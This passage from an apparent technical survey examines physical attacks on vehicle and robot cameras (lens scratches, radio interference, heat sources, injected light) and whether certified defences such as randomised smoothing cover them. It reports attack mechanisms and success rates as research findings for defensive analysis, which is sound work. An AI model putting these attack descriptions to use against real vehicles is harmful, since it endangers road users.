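The researchers also engraved real covers and filmed an approaching car. In the strongest daytime case, the estimated distance to the car rose from 20 metres through a clean cover to about 26 metres through the scratched one. At night, with the car's lights off, the same covers changed the average estimate by less than 2%, which is good evidence that the streak caused the error. A second viewpoint did not prevent errors either, as a stereo camera system with a scratch on one lens reported a surface about 2 metres ahead when the real one was 21 metres away.

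The energy criterion does not apply here, since the light comes from other road users. One could instead classify the attack by where the attacker acted, which was on the camera. The dependence criterion also points to the camera, because a clean camera beside the scratched one would not record the streak. Visibility is harder to apply. A careful inspection might find the scratch, but it looks like ordinary wear, and nobody watching the road would see the streak.

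### Electromagnetic interference

An attacker can also disturb the camera's electronics with radio waves. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (Köhler, Baker and Martinovic, 2021) demonstrates this on CCD sensors, an older type still common in science and industry. In a CCD, the charge from every pixel travels through a chain of components to one shared measuring circuit. Radio waves can add charge on the way, and the sensor cannot separate it from charge produced by light.

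The team could brighten individual pixels without a line of sight to the camera, but could not darken them. Without access to the video, they also could not synchronise the interference with the readout. They thought the interference was unlikely to reproduce a chosen picture exactly under real conditions, and showed instead that it could disrupt barcode scanning.

They distinguish attacks that feed a sensor the physical quantity it is built to measure from attacks that alter the signal after the sensing element. This makes the energy criterion stricter by moving its boundary from the lens to the photodiode. It clearly separates radio interference from light, but it groups lasers, flickering lamps and printed patches together.

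Interference can also corrupt an image after the sensor's readings have been digitised. Liao, Yan and colleagues, in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025), studied cameras that send each row of the image as a packet of data. If interference destroys a packet, the camera's software matches later rows to the wrong part of the colour mosaic, and strips of false colour appear. They simulated these strips on 10,000 driving images. Under the most severe attack, the mean average precision of three detectors fell from 0.74–0.84 to 0.21–0.38 across the driving conditions they compared.

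A comparison of the simulation with 300 images from real attacks found no statistically significant difference in the damage to detectors, and the damage rose with the severity of the attack in a similar way. This does not prove that the two are equivalent. Electromagnetic interference is a sensor attack by all three criteria.

### Heat and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record the radiation that warm objects give off, and some developers of self-driving cars use them to find pedestrians in darkness or fog. In *The Heat is On* (2026), Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues showed that a hot object in view can cause the camera's own processing to spoil the picture.

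One weakness is in equalisation, the step that spreads the readings over the available grey levels to improve contrast. In scenes with large temperature differences, the usual method can stretch the whole range evenly. If the readings run from 6,500 to 7,500 and the camera maps them to grey levels from 0 to 255, a pedestrian who reads 250 units above the background stands out by about 64 levels. If a hot object extends the range to 11,500, the difference shrinks to about 13 levels, even though the pedestrian is as warm as before and the hot object may be elsewhere in the frame.

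Calibration is another weakness. The camera regularly corrects its pixels for drift, and a hot shape in view during a correction can become part of it. The shape then stays in the picture for minutes after the heat source has gone. Reflections inside the camera can also create a ghost image of a hot object elsewhere in the frame.

Exploiting the equalisation flaw lowered mean average precision for pedestrians by up to 50%, and by 45% in models that combine thermal and ordinary images. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the miss rate for real pedestrians reached 100%, and attempts to create false obstacles succeeded up to 91% of the time. The heat sources in the outdoor tests were at most a few metres from the camera, so these results are weak evidence about attacks from farther away.

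An earlier attack also used heat but relied on none of these flaws. *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a board of warm bulbs that hid a pedestrian from a detector. According to a survey of thermal attacks, *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (Aaryan and Zhou, 2026), the board lowered the detector's average precision by 34.5%. Other researchers have put hot and cold patches on clothing. In these cases the camera correctly records an unusual pattern of heat, and the error occurs in the detector, much as it would with a printed patch.

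### Where the criteria disagree

The table shows whether each criterion places an attack on the scene or on the sensor.

| Attack | Where the energy enters | What a person could see | Dependence on the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | Scene | Scene | Scene |
| Laser bands | Sensor | Sensor | Sensor |
| Flickering lamp on an object | Scene | Sensor | Sensor |
| Near-infrared pattern projected onto a sign | Scene | Sensor | Sensor |
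| Near-infrared display in front of a sign | Unclear | Sensor | Sensor |
| Visible display in front of a sign | Unclear | Scene | Scene |
| Scratched lens cover | No answer | Mostly sensor | Sensor |
| Electromagnetic interference | Sensor | Sensor | Sensor |
| Hot object that upsets a thermal camera's processing | Scene | Sensor | Sensor |
| Hot and cold patches on clothing | Scene | Sensor | Scene |

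The last row is the best argument against using visibility as a criterion. People cannot see the patches' heat, but any working thermal camera would record it correctly.

Dependence on the camera is the most informative of the three, but it is a matter of degree. Even a printed patch can fail on a camera that records colours differently or has a different resolution. The result also depends on which camera replaces the original. A longer exposure weakens GhostStripe's stripes, but the spinning display needs a fairly long exposure to appear complete.

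Researchers who classify attacks by where they act also disagree. Guo and colleagues separate changes to objects from interference with cameras, and they count light projected onto a sign as a change to an object. The classification by He and colleagues has three groups: changes to the scene, active use of light, and changes to the camera. The second group includes both infrared reflections off signs and lasers fired into the lens.

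### What sensor attacks bypass

Injected light arrives before the digital image pipeline begins, and the readings it produces go through the same steps as any others, from demosaicing to gamma encoding. The common description of sensor attacks as bypassing the pipeline is therefore wrong for injected light. Light reflected from an object goes through the same process, and Sayles and colleagues had to allow for the camera's colour correction and gamma encoding to predict how their stripes would look. Some attacks depend on the pipeline. FLASH exploits the merging of exposures, and two of the three thermal attacks exploit equalisation and calibration.

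The light does bypass protection of the data. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading an image, and a digital signature shows whether anyone has changed the file since the camera signed it. Neither can show whether the light that reached the sensor gave a true picture of the scene. If the stripes are already in the readings when the camera signs the file, the false picture carries a valid signature.

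In SLASH, the attacker never touches the camera's electronics, its software or the data it sends. The University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (2026) notes that heat can likewise trigger the flaws in thermal cameras without anyone hacking the device.

Electromagnetic interference can fall on either side of this line. It can add charge inside a CCD before the sensor digitises the reading, so a signature applied later would authenticate the false value. It can also cause packets to be lost after digitisation. A check that the sensor computes before transmission could then reveal that a row is missing, but could not restore it.

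### The resulting images or the attacker's position?

A model receives an array of numbers with no record of how they were produced. Depth software treats a streak from a scratch as ordinary picture content, as He and colleagues observe. A defence that works on the array, whether by proof, retraining or cleaning, therefore depends on which images the attacker can produce. Such a defence works the same whether a magenta disc comes from infrared or visible light.

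Zimmer and colleagues argue that PatchCleanser, a certified defence against patches, cannot handle their attack, partly because the pattern covers the whole sign. A printed pattern of the same size would cause the same difficulty. They also tried adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, but it reduced the attack's success rate only from 95% to 63%.

The attacker's position affects these defences only by determining which images the attacker can produce. A flickering lamp brightens an object row by row in proportion to how much light its surface reflects, while light sent into the lens adds to bright and dark surfaces alike. A scratch produces a streak, a lost packet gives false colours, and a hot object can change the contrast of an entire thermal image. These changes to the pixels have very little in common, so whether a defence carries over has to be judged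 separately for each set of images rather than for sensor attacks in general.

Defences built into the camera, by contrast, have to interrupt the physical process behind the attack, and the attack's position does not reliably predict whether they will. An infrared filter stops one of the two displays made by Kühr and colleagues but not the other, though both stand in front of the sign. The same difficulty arises with heat sources. Bhupathiraju and colleagues changed the equalisation step so that a hot object no longer compressed the contrast in the rest of the picture, which cut the loss of precision from 50% to 4%. That change would not obviously help against hot and cold patches, because the camera already records them correctly. Aaryan and Zhou therefore recommend controls on the camera's processing for the first kind of attack, and detectors that can handle plausible but misleading heat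 patterns for the second.

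## When a proof about pixels still holds for an attack on the sensor

A certified defence comes with a proof about a stated set of images. The proof still applies to a sensor attack if all the frames the attacker can produce belong to that set.

### The containment condition

Let x be the clean frame, y its correct label and D the defended model. A(x) is the perturbation set in the proof, and S(x) is the set of frames that a sensor attacker could make the camera deliver instead of x. The argument has three premises:

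1. D(x′) = y for every image x′ in A(x). The certificate for x establishes this.
2. D's answer depends only on the array of pixels it receives.
3. S(x) ⊆ A(x), meaning that every frame the sensor attacker can produce is also in A(x).

If all three are true, D answers correctly on every frame in S(x), and the certificate carries over.

The first premise is stronger than it may look. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) explains that a certificate has to account for every attacker within the threat model, including one who knows the defence and all the model's parameters. A sensor attacker who stays inside A(x) therefore gains nothing from that knowledge.

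The second premise makes the cause of a change irrelevant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on neural networks with built-in guarantees, notes that its mathematics doesn't require intent, so a faulty street lamp would count just as a laser would. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses similar reasoning to protect robots controlled by a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Its guarantee depends only on whether the visible change fits inside a square of a stated size, not on what the patch looks like or how the attacker made it. In simulation the defence also worked against altered object textures, although success rates varied widely between tasks.

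Sensor attacks put the third premise in doubt. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) ranks attackers by containment. One attacker is stronger than another if it can make every change to any image that the other can make, so a defence that stops the stronger attacker also stops the weaker one.

Containment in A(x) is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) note in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that a certificate can fail for an image on which the model is stable. Similarly, the proof does not cover a sensor attack that leaves A(x), but the model may still answer correctly.

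### A band of five rows

Suppose injected light raises one colour channel by 0.3 across five full rows of a 224 × 224 pixel image whose values range from 0 to 1. The band covers 5 × 224 = 1,120 pixels, or 2.2% of the image. A 32 × 32 pixel patch has almost the same area, 1,024 pixels.

The L-infinity distance from the clean image is 0.3. The L2 distance is √(1,120 × 0.3²), or about 10. Both figures assume that no value reaches the top of the scale, since a value of 0.9 could rise by only 0.1.

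The table shows which perturbation sets contain this band. The second row uses the radius from the main ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues. The fourth uses an extension that Xiang and colleagues analyse, in which the patch can be any rectangle of a given area.

| Perturbation set | Contains the band? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity distance up to 4/255 | No | The band's distance is about 19 times as large |
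| L2 distance up to 0.14 | No | The band's distance is about 70 times as large |
| Any patch of 32 by 32 pixels | No | The band is 224 pixels wide |
| Any rectangle covering up to 2% of the image | No | The band covers 2.2%, though one of four rows would fit |
| Any full-width band of up to five rows | Yes | The set describes this attack |

The third row shows why area alone is a poor guide. The band and the square patch change about the same number of pixels, but the smallest square that contains the band is the entire image. The last two rows are more encouraging because a defender can choose a patch set with a different shape. The proof must then hold for that shape, which a certificate for small squares doesn't guarantee.

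### Wider and stronger, but less finely controlled

Injected light is a fair example of an attack that the usual small-distance rules leave out, because it can create a band across the full width of the frame and alter pixel values far more than those rules allow. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argued that the security case for such rules was much weaker than for other possible rules, and called for new abstractions of realistic threats.

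An attacker who shines light on the sensor has much less control over the details of the image than one who uses a patch. With one band of fixed height and strength, the attacker can choose only where it starts, which gives 220 possible frames. Even that choice may not be available, since Köhler and colleagues' bands fell at random vertical positions. In a 32-by-32 patch, the attacker sets 3,072 numbers, each to any of 256 values, so the number of possible patches at a single position has about 7,400 digits.

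*A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen, 2019) defines three levels of security for sensors in general, based on attackers whose goals range from merely disturbing a reading to injecting a precise signal. Köhler and colleagues' bands are close to mere disturbance, whereas a certified patch defence has to withstand an attacker with exact control of every pixel in the patch.

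A standard certificate therefore doesn't cover the band, yet it must hold for finely tuned patterns that no flickering light could produce. A proof for bands alone could be much easier. There are only 220 possible frames, so a defender could get a complete proof for that set by running the model on each one. Allowing every strength up to 0.3 in steps of 1/255 gives 16,720 frames, which is still manageable.

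The real set is hard to describe. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, observe that real-world changes can be virtually impossible to write down as equations. They train a generator on pairs of original and altered images and use its outputs as the perturbation set. One of their requirements, a version of the third premise, is that for each real altered image x̃, the learned set must contain some x′ with d(x′, x̃) < δ, where d measures the difference between two images and δ is a small tolerance. They learned a set of lighting changes from photographs of the same scenes under different lighting, then trained image-segmentation models with certified robustness to that set.

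The same method could be tried on pairs of clean and attacked frames, but it would leave two gaps. A real frame can be within δ of the learned set without being in it. Researchers can check the requirement only on the pairs they have collected, and an attacker may produce a frame unlike any of them. A learned set can therefore give good evidence for the third premise but can't prove it.

### The missing clean frame

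In the formulas, x is the frame that the camera would have delivered at the same instant without the attack. The camera never records this frame, and a frame from a moment earlier only approximates it, because the car has moved and the random noise is different.

Researchers usually certify labelled test images. Certified accuracy, the share of these images for which the proof holds, estimates how well the defence will do in use. Xiang and colleagues state that they do not aim to guarantee a correct answer for any individual image outside the test set. The estimate is reliable only if the scenes under attack resemble the test images, so an attacker who waits for dark, wet evenings would make it less reliable.

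The alternative is to start from the received frame x′. Zargarbashi and colleagues define an inverse set as every clean image from which the attacker could have made x′. If D gives the same answer on x′ and throughout the inverse set, it must also give that answer on the unseen x. For small-distance and patch sets, the inverse set is A(x′), because the change from x to x′ can also be made in reverse. The two sets differ for injected light, which only adds to the sensor's readings. If the attack could have raised a value by up to 0.3, the clean value behind a received 0.8 could have been anything from 0.5 to 0.8.

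This kind of certificate guarantees that the model's answer matches the one it would give on the clean frame. If the model would misread the clean frame, the certified answer is wrong too.

Some defences cannot certify an attacked image if the clean image was certified and the attack changed the model's answer. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves this for earlier defences that cover parts of the image with masks and compare the model's answers. If the clean image is certified, the model answers correctly under every mask. When a patch then changes the answer on the unmasked image, one of the masks hides the whole patch, and under that mask the model still answers correctly. The answers now disagree, so the attacked image cannot be certified, although the defence can still recover the right label.

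Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by applying different numbers of masks to images that appear clean and images that appear patched. On ImageNet, with a patch 16 pixels wide, their method reached a certified accuracy of 35.1% on attacked images, compared with zero for PatchCURE, a leading earlier method.

The proof assumes that every received image is either clean or a clean image with a patch on it. A sensor attack can break this assumption undetected. Suppose an attacker blinds the camera, and the model gives the same wrong label to a pure white frame and to every image near it. The model's label for the white frame would then be certified, even though the clean frame was very different. The certificate shows that the label is stable across the images near the received frame (the inverse set), but it doesn't check that the clean frame is one of them.

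### Light that spreads over the frame

The band in the example has sharp edges, and nothing changes outside it. In a real camera, flare spreads some of the light beyond the band. *Veiling Glare in High Dynamic Range Imaging* (Talvala, Adams and colleagues, 2007) reports that this veiling glare lowers contrast everywhere in the picture. The light can also come from outside the field of view.

How much this glare matters depends on the camera. According to Talvala and colleagues, it is too weak to show up in an ordinary image if the lens is good and no pixels are saturated. But an attack with a strong light can easily saturate pixels, and HDR capture can reveal glare that a single exposure would not.

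Even very faint glare can put a frame outside a perturbation set. If it raises every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by one step out of 255, the L2 distance is about 1.5, more than ten times the radius of 0.14 in the table. The patch set also excludes the frame, because the glare changes every pixel. An L-infinity set with a limit of 4/255 allows the glare, but not the band that caused it.

Published simulations can hide this problem. When Köhler and colleagues extracted bands from their recordings to overlay them on driving videos, they removed every pixel with values of 10 or less out of 255 in each colour channel. This sensibly separated the bands from the dark background, but it also removed any fainter light around them, so a proof that covers the simulated frames may not cover the real ones.

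Subtracting the glare afterwards is not a general solution, because each pixel receives a little light from millions of others. McCann Imaging's *Glare Spread Function (GSF)* quotes an international standard, ISO 9358, according to which the light in the scene cannot be calculated from the camera's response.

Automatic exposure, tone mapping and the merging of exposures can spread the effect much further, as in the FLASH attack. Domeke and colleagues write the attacked frame as H(X₁ + Q₁, …, Xₙ + Qₙ), where each X is a clean exposure, each Q is the light added to it, and H is the camera's merging and tone mapping. H is usually secret, so an outsider can't write down S(x) even if they know exactly what light was injected.

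A certificate for printed patches is also an idealisation. A white sticker scatters light in the lens and slightly shifts the automatic exposure, so a photograph of it is never exactly in the patch set. A light shining into the lens has the same effects, but they can be larger because the light can be far brighter than a sticker.

The third premise can be relaxed to allow for some of the spread. The proof can start from any certified image with the same correct label, not only the frame the camera would have recorded without the attack. If injected light darkens the whole frame through automatic exposure and also leaves a band, the starting point can be the darkened frame without the band. The proof then applies if the model is certified on that frame and the frame with the band lies within the certified set around it. Certified accuracy on ordinary test images doesn't measure how often this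 works, so researchers would also have to certify suitably darkened ones.

### Attacks that last for many frames

An attack on a moving car affects many frames in a row, whereas most certificates cover one image. If the model processes each frame separately and every frame has a valid certificate, every answer is correct, even if the band moves between frames. A model that takes several frames at once needs a proof that covers changes to all of them together.

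Lu and colleagues certify a robot's complete run only if every decision in it passes their test, and they allow the patch to move between decisions. In ten trials with a real robot arm, a printed patch cut the success rate from 90% to 40%. The defence raised it to 60%, but only 30% of the trials were both successful and certified throughout. Ten trials are too few for precise rates, but the gap shows how easily a single uncertain frame can leave a whole run uncertified. The certificate guarantees only that the robot's actions stay close to those the model would choose with the patch masked out, so guaranteeing success at the task requires a further assumption.

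An attacker's light in one frame can change the exposure time of the next. The second frame should then be compared with what the camera would have recorded at the altered exposure time but without that light. Lu and colleagues similarly compare each action with the model's masked prediction for the position the robot has actually reached.

### What no function of the image can recover

Some sensor attacks defeat every defence that works on the image alone, certified or not, because they can make different scenes produce the same image. For example, two scenes might differ only in a road sign, which reads "stop" in one and gives a speed limit in the other. If injected light saturates every pixel on the sign, both scenes can produce exactly the same image.

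A defence that receives only z must treat the two scenes alike. If D(z) is "stop", it is wrong for the second scene, and if it is the speed limit, it is wrong for the first. Choosing at random can't make the defence right more than half the time on both scenes, because the probabilities of the two answers add up to at most 1. A larger model, more training data or a cleaning step before the model doesn't change this, since the result is still a function of z.

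In the notation used above, if S(x₁) and S(x₂) have an image in common and the correct labels differ, any classifier must get at least one of x₁ and x₂ wrong under attack. Bhagoji and colleagues call such a pair adversarially indistinguishable, and use these pairs to calculate the lowest possible error rate under attack for two equally common classes. Suppose a test set has ten images of each class, and at most four indistinguishable pairs can be formed without using an image twice. Any classifier must then make at least four errors in 20, or 20%, and they prove that some classifier achieves this rate.

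With more classes, the pattern of overlaps also matters. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) records the overlaps in a conflict hypergraph and calculates the lowest possible error from it. If three images from different classes can all become the same image, a classifier can be right at most a third of the time on average across the three. If each pair can become the same image but all three cannot, a classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels can be right half the time.

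The same argument limits how far a defender can enlarge A(x) to cover strong light. An L-infinity set with a limit of 0.3 contains the five-row band. But for any picture whose values all lie between 0.2 and 0.8, it also contains the grey image with every value at 0.5. No defence can certify different labels for two such pictures, because both sets contain that grey image.

Light can also destroy information without saturating a pixel. If a pixel collects 36 photons on average in one scene and 16 in another, the difference of 20 is usually visible above the random fluctuation. If the attacker adds 10,000 photons and the pixel still does not saturate, the typical fluctuation rises to about 100, and a single reading is almost useless for telling the two scenes apart.

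A restored picture may still look convincing. *Learning to See Through Dazzle* (2024) describes a neural network that fills in the areas saturated by a laser. Where the recording contains nothing of the scene, the network can only fill in what its training images make likely. That may be right most of the time, but it can't be right for both road signs. The system also has an optical element that spreads the laser light before it reaches the sensor. The argument doesn't apply to this element, because it changes the image that the sensor records. Other sensors, maps and earlier frames can also help, since they may contain information that is missing from z.

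### Why empirical defences need new measurements

An empirical defence has no proof, so it has no set A(x) on which to base the argument. Its designers can list the attacks it withstood, but the images in those tests are a tiny sample of what an attacker could make. Even if a sensor attack produces only images of the same general kind, the defence may fail on one of them. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) likewise points out that trying real attacks on an image cannot establish that it deserves a certificate, because the attacks may miss the harmful changes.

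According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, many defences seemed robust until someone tested them with a better search for attacks. A sensor attack is a new test of this kind, and earlier results don't predict how well a defence will handle it. A defence that looks for small, busy patches might miss a smooth band across the whole frame, while one trained on varied lighting might cope well.

Someone therefore has to measure the defence again, with real light and a real camera, against an attacker who adapts the light to it. Few such measurements exist. Kühr and colleagues found in their survey that defences that improve the model or adjust its inputs mostly ignore the earlier stages of the camera.

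## Certified defences against small pixel changes

Randomised smoothing is the usual way to certify a large image classifier. It proves that the classifier's answer stays the same for every change to the image up to some L2 distance, called the certified radius. *RRISE* (2026), a study of ways to calculate the radius with less computation, notes that the guarantee holds for any perturbation within the radius, "no matter its source", so it would cover light shone into a lens if the light changed the image by no more than that distance.

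### From noisy copies to a certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with an ordinary classifier f, which can have any design. They make many copies of the image x and add different random noise to each. The noise is Gaussian, which means that every number in the image shifts by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The classifier f labels each copy, and the label with the most votes becomes the answer of a new, smoothed classifier g:

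g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same answer for every image whose L2 distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.977 becomes about 2. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, researchers often use the simpler radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is never larger than the full one.

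The proof is based on the worst classifier that fits the votes. Changing the image by δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. Among all classifiers that give the top label with probability p_A before the shift, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the top label's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and the top label's probability is at least as high for any other classifier with the same p_A.

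Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a road sign get the label "stop". The true probability could be slightly below 90%, so the calculation uses a lower limit that holds with 99.9% confidence, here about 0.897. Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.26, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.26 = 0.63. If 99,000 copies got the label "stop", the radius would be about 1.15. Even if all 100,000 did, it would be only about 1.91, because the lower limit would still be slightly below 1.

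The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong. In the tests by Cohen and colleagues, each certified radius had at most a 0.1% chance of being too large.

The formula works for any classifier f, but the radius is useful only if f can recognise very noisy pictures. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) applied standard smoothing to classifiers trained with and without noise. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified at some radius for 56.5% of images when f was trained with noise, and 0.4% when it was not. A defender therefore usually has to retrain the model with noise or put a denoiser in front of it.

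More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. In 2019 the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of ImageNet pictures correctly at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Later researchers have raised certified accuracy considerably, partly by removing the noise before classification. A 2022 method by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single model to denoise and classify in one step.

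*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) presents a system that predicts the best noise level, σ, for each image and then smooths with it. An attacker could try to change the predicted σ, so the system also certifies that prediction by smoothing. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build a network whose outputs for any two inputs differ by no more than the L2 distance between those inputs. With two classes, for example, a positive output might mean "stop" and a negative one "speed limit". If the output is 0.8, no change to the image smaller than 0.8 in L2 distance can make it negative. The method uses no random noise, so the certificate has no chance of statistical error, but the restriction on the network lowers its accuracy.

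| Method | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1.0 | Certified at radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original smoothing, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Separate denoiser, 2022 method rerun in 2025 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 24.0% |
| Denoising and classification in one model, 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Noise level predicted for each image, 2025 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |
| Network with limited sensitivity, 2026 | Not reported | 22.4% | Not reported |

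The second row comes from a rerun by Sun and colleagues. Both that row and the 2019 row show the best noise level for each radius, whereas the system that predicts σ must cover all radii at once. The network by Hu and colleagues does better at small distances. A second version, trained for a radius of about 0.14, reached 41.2%.

Small differences in the table mean little. Lei and colleagues tested 500 images, so a result near 50% is uncertain by about four percentage points either way. The choice of classifier also affects the results. When Lei and colleagues reran the 2022 method with a smaller classifier than Sun and colleagues used, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was only 41.4%.

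Lin and colleagues report 58.2% at radius 0.5 and 46.5% at radius 1.0, without noise training. Their method replaces most of the noisy copies with a formula that approximates how noise affects the classifier's output. The votes they count come from this approximation, and their bound on its error contains an unspecified constant. Although they call the results formal guarantees, the figures are better read as estimates of what a vote over actual noisy copies would certify.

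Researchers use such shortcuts because certification is slow. Lin and colleagues found that standard smoothing takes about two minutes to certify one ImageNet picture on a powerful graphics processor. The smaller model by Lei and colleagues takes 6 seconds if it uses 10,000 copies instead of 100,000, which is still far too slow to certify every frame from a moving car.

Getting an answer without a certificate takes much less computing time. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but with so few votes the system has to abstain when the result is close. An attack within the certified radius cannot change the smoothed classifier's true answer, but it may bring the vote so close to even that the system often abstains.

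### The band is too large for the radius

Sun and colleagues have formalised their proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematics, so the reasoning is unlikely to be wrong. However, the proofs cover only small pixel changes, and injected light can cause larger ones.

The five-row band from the previous section has an L2 size of about 10. The largest radius that Cohen and colleagues report for ImageNet is 3.0, at which they certified 12% of images, and the later studies report only smaller radii, so the band fails the containment condition. Even a single row raised by 0.3 has an L2 size of about 4.5, which is still too large. To fit inside a radius of 1.0, a five-row band could raise one colour channel by only about 0.03, or 8 steps out of 255, instead of 0.3.

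Adding more noise would not realistically extend the radius to 10. With 100,000 copies and a unanimous vote, the radius is about 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 2.6, more than two and a half times the whole range from black to white. Using more copies is also impractical, because at σ = 1 a radius of 10 would take about 10²⁴ copies, all with the same label.

Higher resolution should not help much against a band that fills a fixed share of the picture. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures tolerate more noise. If the width and height both double, averaging each block of two by two pixels halves the noise, so σ and the radius can roughly double. But the band then covers four times as many pixels, so its L2 size doubles too.

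None of this proves that the band would fool a smoothed classifier. Cohen and colleagues prove that R is the largest radius that can be certified from the vote probabilities alone. For any larger change, some classifier with the same probabilities would give a different answer, but that classifier need not be the one in use. For example, a classifier that labels every image "stop" can never change its answer, yet 100,000 noisy copies certify it only up to 3.8σ. A real smoothed classifier might ignore a band across the sky but misread a sign with a band across it. The certificate doesn't determine the result in either case, so both would need testing.

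Smoothing can protect against some of the faintest effects of injected light. The faint glare from the previous section has an L2 size of about 1.5, which is within the radius of 2.0 at which Lei and colleagues certified 32.6% of their test images. Strong light that leaves a clear band as well as glare would still fall outside that radius.

### Certificates over physical parameters

A proof of robustness may still be possible for a change with a large L2 distance if a few numbers describe the change. Raising every value in a 224-by-224 colour picture by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of about 39, but one number, the increase in brightness, describes the whole change. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certifies classifiers against changes of this kind by adding randomness to that number instead of to each pixel. In the paper's tests, random brightness changes of up to 40% cut an ImageNet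 classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

They write the changed image as φ(x, α), where x is the original, α is the parameter and φ is a fixed function. The attacker may choose any α in a stated range. To classify an image, the defence applies φ with many random values of α and takes a vote. The proof then gives a range of α over which the answer cannot change:

g(φ(x, α)) = g(x) for every α in that range

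Brightness shows why this can cover such large changes. Raising the brightness by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as raising it by 0.3, so the random change and the attacker's change add up. The formula of Cohen and colleagues assumes nothing about the classifier, so it can be applied to the single brightness value. If the random brightness changes have a standard deviation of 0.2 and 90,000 of 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius is 0.2 × 1.26, or about 0.25. A brightness change of 0.25 has an L2 size of nearly 100, about ten times that of the band.

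Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with another parameter. Contrast changes and Gaussian blur are both resolvable. For example, a blur of width 3 followed by one of width 4 equals a single blur of width 5. The best kind of randomness differs between resolvable transformations. For blur, Li and colleagues found that an exponential distribution gave better certificates than a normal distribution.

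Rotation is harder because the pixels of a rotated picture don't line up with the original grid, so software has to estimate new values from neighbouring pixels. Rotating by 10 degrees and then by 20 therefore gives a slightly different picture from rotating once by 30. Li and colleagues calculate the error from this estimation at many sampled angles and prove a limit on how much it can grow between them. On ImageNet they reached a certified accuracy of 30.4% for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

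Each proof depends on a known model of how the parameter changes the image. The model for brightness is addition, the model for blur is the shape of the blur, and the model for rotation includes the rule for estimating new pixel values. A proof over camera motion would use the camera's position and angle as parameters. Its model would also need the distance to each object, because sideways movement shifts nearby objects across the picture more than distant ones.

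The proof covers only the transformation it models. A certificate for uniform brightness changes doesn't apply when only five rows become brighter. Li and colleagues found in tests that their classifiers handled some kinds of image damage better even though they had not planned for them, but no proof guarantees this.

### Injected light and the secret ISP

A brief search found no published certificate that covers light injected into a camera. It was too short to show that none exists.

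Nothing in the mathematics rules out a certified defence against light bands. Li and colleagues say that their approach can extend to other attacks that change an input greatly but have only a few parameters. A simple band fits that description because a few numbers specify its position, height, colour and strength. The shutter model of Köhler and colleagues, which closely predicted the height of bands on two cameras, provides part of the model that such a defence would need.

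The ISP converts the raw readings described by that shutter model into the finished picture. Suppose light adds 0.1 to the raw readings of two pixels, one at 0.05 and the other at 0.6, and the camera applies a typical gamma encoding, raising each value to the power 1/2.2. In the finished picture, the dark pixel rises from about 0.26 to 0.42 and the bright one from about 0.79 to 0.85. A proof that assumes the light adds 0.1 to both finished values would cover a picture that this camera never produces.

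A defender could include the gamma encoding in φ if it were the only step. But outsiders rarely know the other steps, and some of them, such as white balance, can spread the light's effect across the whole frame.

A defence that works only from the finished picture faces a further difficulty, because φ must give one result for each combination of image and parameter. A camera might produce the same clean picture with a short exposure in bright surroundings or a long one in dim surroundings. The same flash would leave a taller band in the long exposure, so φ(x, α) would need two different values. Adding the exposure time as a parameter removes this ambiguity, but only if the defender knows the exposure time or proves the result for every possible one.

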